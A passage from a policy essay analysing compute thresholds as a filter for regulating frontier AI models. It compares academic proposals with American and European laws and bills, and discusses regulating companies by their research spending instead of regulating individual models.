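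If false alarms do much less harm than misses, the threshold should be fairly low. Heim and Koessler described three options, based on the models of 2024. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP or more would cover only models larger than any known one, where unpleasant surprises were most likely. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would include the leading models, some of which had shown early signs of dangerous capabilities, and would let governments check companies' assurances about them. One between 10^24 and 10^25 would add a margin of safety but require many unnecessary tests. They called this option very cautious, though they thought it might become justified if society adapted too slowly to more capable models.

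Transformer defended the filter in the weeks after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024. It argued that critics who wanted to regulate only models with proven dangers had overlooked the need to test every new model to find the dangerous ones. It said this would mean thousands of evaluations of harmless models and would ruin many start-ups. Transformer conceded that testing everything might catch some dangerous models that a compute filter would miss.

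The value of filtering by compute first depends on how much work it takes to test a model. Zero Energy took months to build but only hours to run, so an existing test can be fairly quick to repeat. If regulators could run a set of automated tests on any model overnight, they would have less reason to leave smaller models out. They can't yet rely on such tests, because getting a model's best performance takes expert work, and a model that fails a test may still have the capability.

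Transformer's own example shows how the filter can miss the model it was meant to catch. It suggested setting a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below the amount people expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, then raising the threshold if tests of models above it found nothing dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 would have fallen in that range. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 might well have fallen below the threshold.

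Transformer anticipated the problem, because o1 had just shown that companies could improve models without larger pre-training runs. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps even inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. It admitted that the last option was "a bit of a fudge". That option is also partly a capability threshold, so a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered.

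### Designs from 2023

Toner and Fist had made a version of the filter argument a year earlier, drawing on workshops that included people skeptical of regulating frontier AI at all. They noticed that "frontier" could mean the models pushing the limits of what AI can do, a group that changes as the field advances. It could also mean every model above some level of risk, which would eventually include models far behind the best. They preferred the first meaning because they thought the government's most pressing problem was that it knew too little about where the technology was going.

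This also affected which duties they recommended. They thought it was too early for mandatory safety tests or training licences, because there were no agreed good practices and government agencies lacked expertise. Heavy requirements, they thought, would also push developers to build systems that the rules did not cover. They favored a registry of large models instead. Developers would tell the government how much compute each model used, how they built it, how it did in tests and how they managed its risks, and nobody could legally sell or use an unregistered model. Once the government knew which of the reported tests were good, it could require them.

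Toner and Fist doubted that compute alone could define frontier models for long. Workshop participants suggested adding other measures, such as scores on standard or dangerous-capability tests, the money or energy spent on a model, or its reach in society, such as its number of users. Test scores would catch an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold missed, and user numbers would catch a mediocre but popular one, though only after its release. Money and energy would add less because both mostly rise with compute.

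The law could combine these criteria by setting a very high compute threshold and using the other criteria to bring in further models, or by covering many models and letting companies exempt themselves. Toner and Fist give the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as an example of the broad approach. This American law makes a wide range of companies potentially liable for copyright infringement but protects those that behave responsibly, for instance by removing material when its owner complains.

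The narrow and broad definitions differ mainly in who has to correct a mistake. Under the narrow definition, the regulator has to find any dangerous model that the threshold missed, which it may not know exists. The broad definition instead requires developers of harmless models to prove that they are harmless. Developers know far more about their own models than the regulator does, so the broad definition should miss fewer dangerous models. But proving harmlessness costs money, which brings back the burden on small developers that a high threshold was supposed to avoid.

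Bas wanted to keep all numbers out of the legislation. His proposed definition for the AI Act covered foundation models with a wide range of high capabilities that came from resource-intensive training, "as defined by benchmarks and thresholds set by the Commission". The European Commission would start with compute and consult scientific and standards bodies when it updated the figure. He advised against using test scores at first, because developers quickly build models that score too high for a test to tell them apart, and could deliberately train a model to do badly. But he wanted the Commission to be able to use test scores later.

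This definition is very flexible, but developers can't apply it until the Commission specifies what "high" and "resource-intensive" mean. It also relies on the Commission to keep acting. The final AI Act sets a numerical threshold that still applies while the Commission delays updating it. Under Bas's definition, the same delay at the start would have left the law without any threshold.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, proposed the strictest of these designs in July 2023. Government or international inspectors would have to oversee training as it happened above a "Frontier" threshold, and training above a higher "Horizon" threshold would be forbidden by default. Inspectors would use a fixed share of the run's compute to test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points. They could pause the run if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions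 in place, and the developer could appeal.

Between the two thresholds, compute serves as a filter to select which developers inspectors visit, and training continues only if the test results allow it. Testing during the run also answers the objection that tests come too late for rules on development. Above the Horizon threshold, compute alone rules out training unless the developer can persuade a supermajority of an expert board that its safety measures are adequate and every participating government agrees. Heim and Koessler would normally object to relying so heavily on a crude measure. The argument for doing so here is that a model far larger than any before might be dangerous before inspectors have finished testing it.

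Dalrymple also proposed that both thresholds rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that the end of a pause would not release a sudden jump in capabilities. An international board of experts could vote to lower them quickly when someone discovered a more efficient method. To close the gap left by distillation, a model's total would include the compute that went into any model that generated its training data, which the European Commission's rules mostly don't count. Models below the Frontier threshold could be tested after training, as long as they had no contact with people or vulnerable computer systems before the tests.

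### How laws combine compute with other tests

A law can cover models that meet both of two tests or models that meet either one. Requiring both reduces false alarms but misses more models that should be covered, while accepting either does the reverse. The table compares the main American and European thresholds for general-purpose models, including one from a bill that never became law.

| Law or bill | Which models or developers it covers | What it requires |
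|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations | Reports on plans, security and test results |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Models above 10^25 FLOP unless the developer rebuts the presumption, and others the Commission designates | Notification, tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that also cost over $100 million | Safety duties for developers |
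| California SB 53, 2025, and New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for large developers | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Models above 10^26 operations, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Risk management, independent audits and incident reports |

The American order was little more than a first filter. Heim and Koessler point out that it required companies to report how they had secured their models and tested them for dangers, but not to do either, though a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. A bad test result triggered no further duty. The order relied mainly on the claim that developers know their compute in advance, because it required reports on planned models as well as existing ones.

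The AI Act relies on the claim that compute tracks capability. It applies its strictest rules to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model above the compute threshold has them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model qualifies, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as parameter count, dataset quality and size, and number of users.

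The Act therefore allows models wrongly caught by the threshold to be exempted and models it misses to be added, which the American order did not. Heim and Koessler thought the Act's duties to reduce risks and secure models might go beyond what a compute threshold can justify, unless the accompanying code of practice made the details depend on test results. They also read the Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models as a sign that the threshold should change as the field advances. On that reading, 10^25 FLOP looks low today, since training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much. The presumption that a model just above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities is now hard to defend, so the right to rebut it matters more than in 2024.

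SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, turned the argument from cost into a legal test with a training-cost threshold of $100 million. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing, and a state agency would have set the compute figure from 2027. As chips became cheaper, $100 million would have bought more compute, so by 2026 the bill would have covered only models trained with more than roughly 3 × 10^26 operations. The effective compute threshold would have risen automatically while better algorithms gave the state a reason to lower it.

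SB 53, which California enacted the following year, uses revenue in place of cost. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model above the threshold, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. The intent test works only because companies plan their compute, so this law also depends on the timing argument. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, but the state sets only the compute threshold for the first stage and leaves this second-stage test to the company.

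In 2023, supporters of compute thresholds said that a high threshold would exempt small companies automatically. The revenue test implies that this is no longer true, since a law would not otherwise need a separate test of size. But revenue measures whether a company can afford its duties, not whether its models are dangerous. A company that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would escape the heaviest duties, even though Anderljung and colleagues had worried about companies that keep a powerful model to themselves.

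SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate smaller models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that legislators had excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. These changes make the law predictable but leave no easy way to deal with a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

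Other American legislators have largely followed this design. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, and finds largely the same definitions, including the 10^26 figure. But the draft applies a revenue test to every frontier developer, not only large ones, so a company with little revenue would not count as a frontier developer at all. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

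Compute may matter even where no law contains a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm could treat the model's training compute as evidence. Because the harm would already have happened, the court could weigh compute with the other evidence instead of setting a threshold. This would give developers a reason to be careful just below a threshold as well as above it, though a ruling would come too late to prevent the harm in that case.

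### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three federal bills. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they demand of developers, and so in how much damage a poor definition of the covered models could do.

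The FRONTIER Act demands the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the duties would vary with the developer's size. Like California's law, the bill depends on compute being countable and known early, and it uses company size to protect small companies. Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised version.

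Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval, based on checks by independent organizations, before releasing an advanced model. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promised oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". This phrase combines the two meanings of "frontier" that Toner and Fist had separated. The difference would matter because an advanced but harmless model would still have to wait for approval.

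The bill takes up the 2023 argument for deployment licences. The licence applies at release, when the model already exists, so the timing argument for using compute is weaker here. The regulator could in principle decide everything from test results, but someone would still have to decide which of the many models released each year need approval, and a compute threshold is an easy way to do that. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

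Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even the company's own staff. This requirement follows from the argument that a model can be dangerous before its release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" and gives no compute figure for the "frontier models" it would regulate. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

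The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is an obvious input to limit because it is the easiest to count. If companies limited it, compute would have a second role, closer to Dalrymple's Horizon threshold than to a filter, because a company could reach its limit even if no test had found a danger.

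Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.7 to 6 each year, it would fall by a factor of about 4 to 15 over that time. To cover the capabilities that require 10^26 today, the compute threshold would therefore have to be between 7 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 when the measures took effect. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, which would help with models the definition missed, but only if someone noticed them.

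### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed applying the rules to the companies that develop the most advanced AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2025, they wrote that a law could identify those companies by, for example, how much they spend on AI research and development. The duties would then apply to the company's conduct as a whole instead of to each model that met the law's criteria.

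Recent events make regulating companies by their research spending more attractive than it would have been in 2023. OpenAI's spending would have put it among the covered companies whether it released GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. A company's total research budget is also a better guide to its ability to build powerful AI than the cost of any single training run, and nobody would have to decide which stages of training belong to the same model. Some of the duties people want, such as preventing theft or isolating a cyber test from the internet, concern how a company operates more than how it built a particular model.

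Spending shares one of compute's weaknesses, because a small company can distill a large company's model, or train an openly released one further, without spending much. Unlike compute, spending also gives a regulator no way to choose which of a company's models need a dangerous-capability evaluation, and companies like Google train huge numbers of models, most of them harmless. A regulator could let the company decide, or place evaluators inside it as the SAFE AI Act would. Otherwise the regulator would probably have to choose the models by compute.

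SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already combine the two approaches by defining models by compute and setting the heavier duties by company size. A law based only on company size would also cover a rich company that had trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP. This would be useful if the company had found a more efficient training method, but wasteful if it only built recommendation systems.
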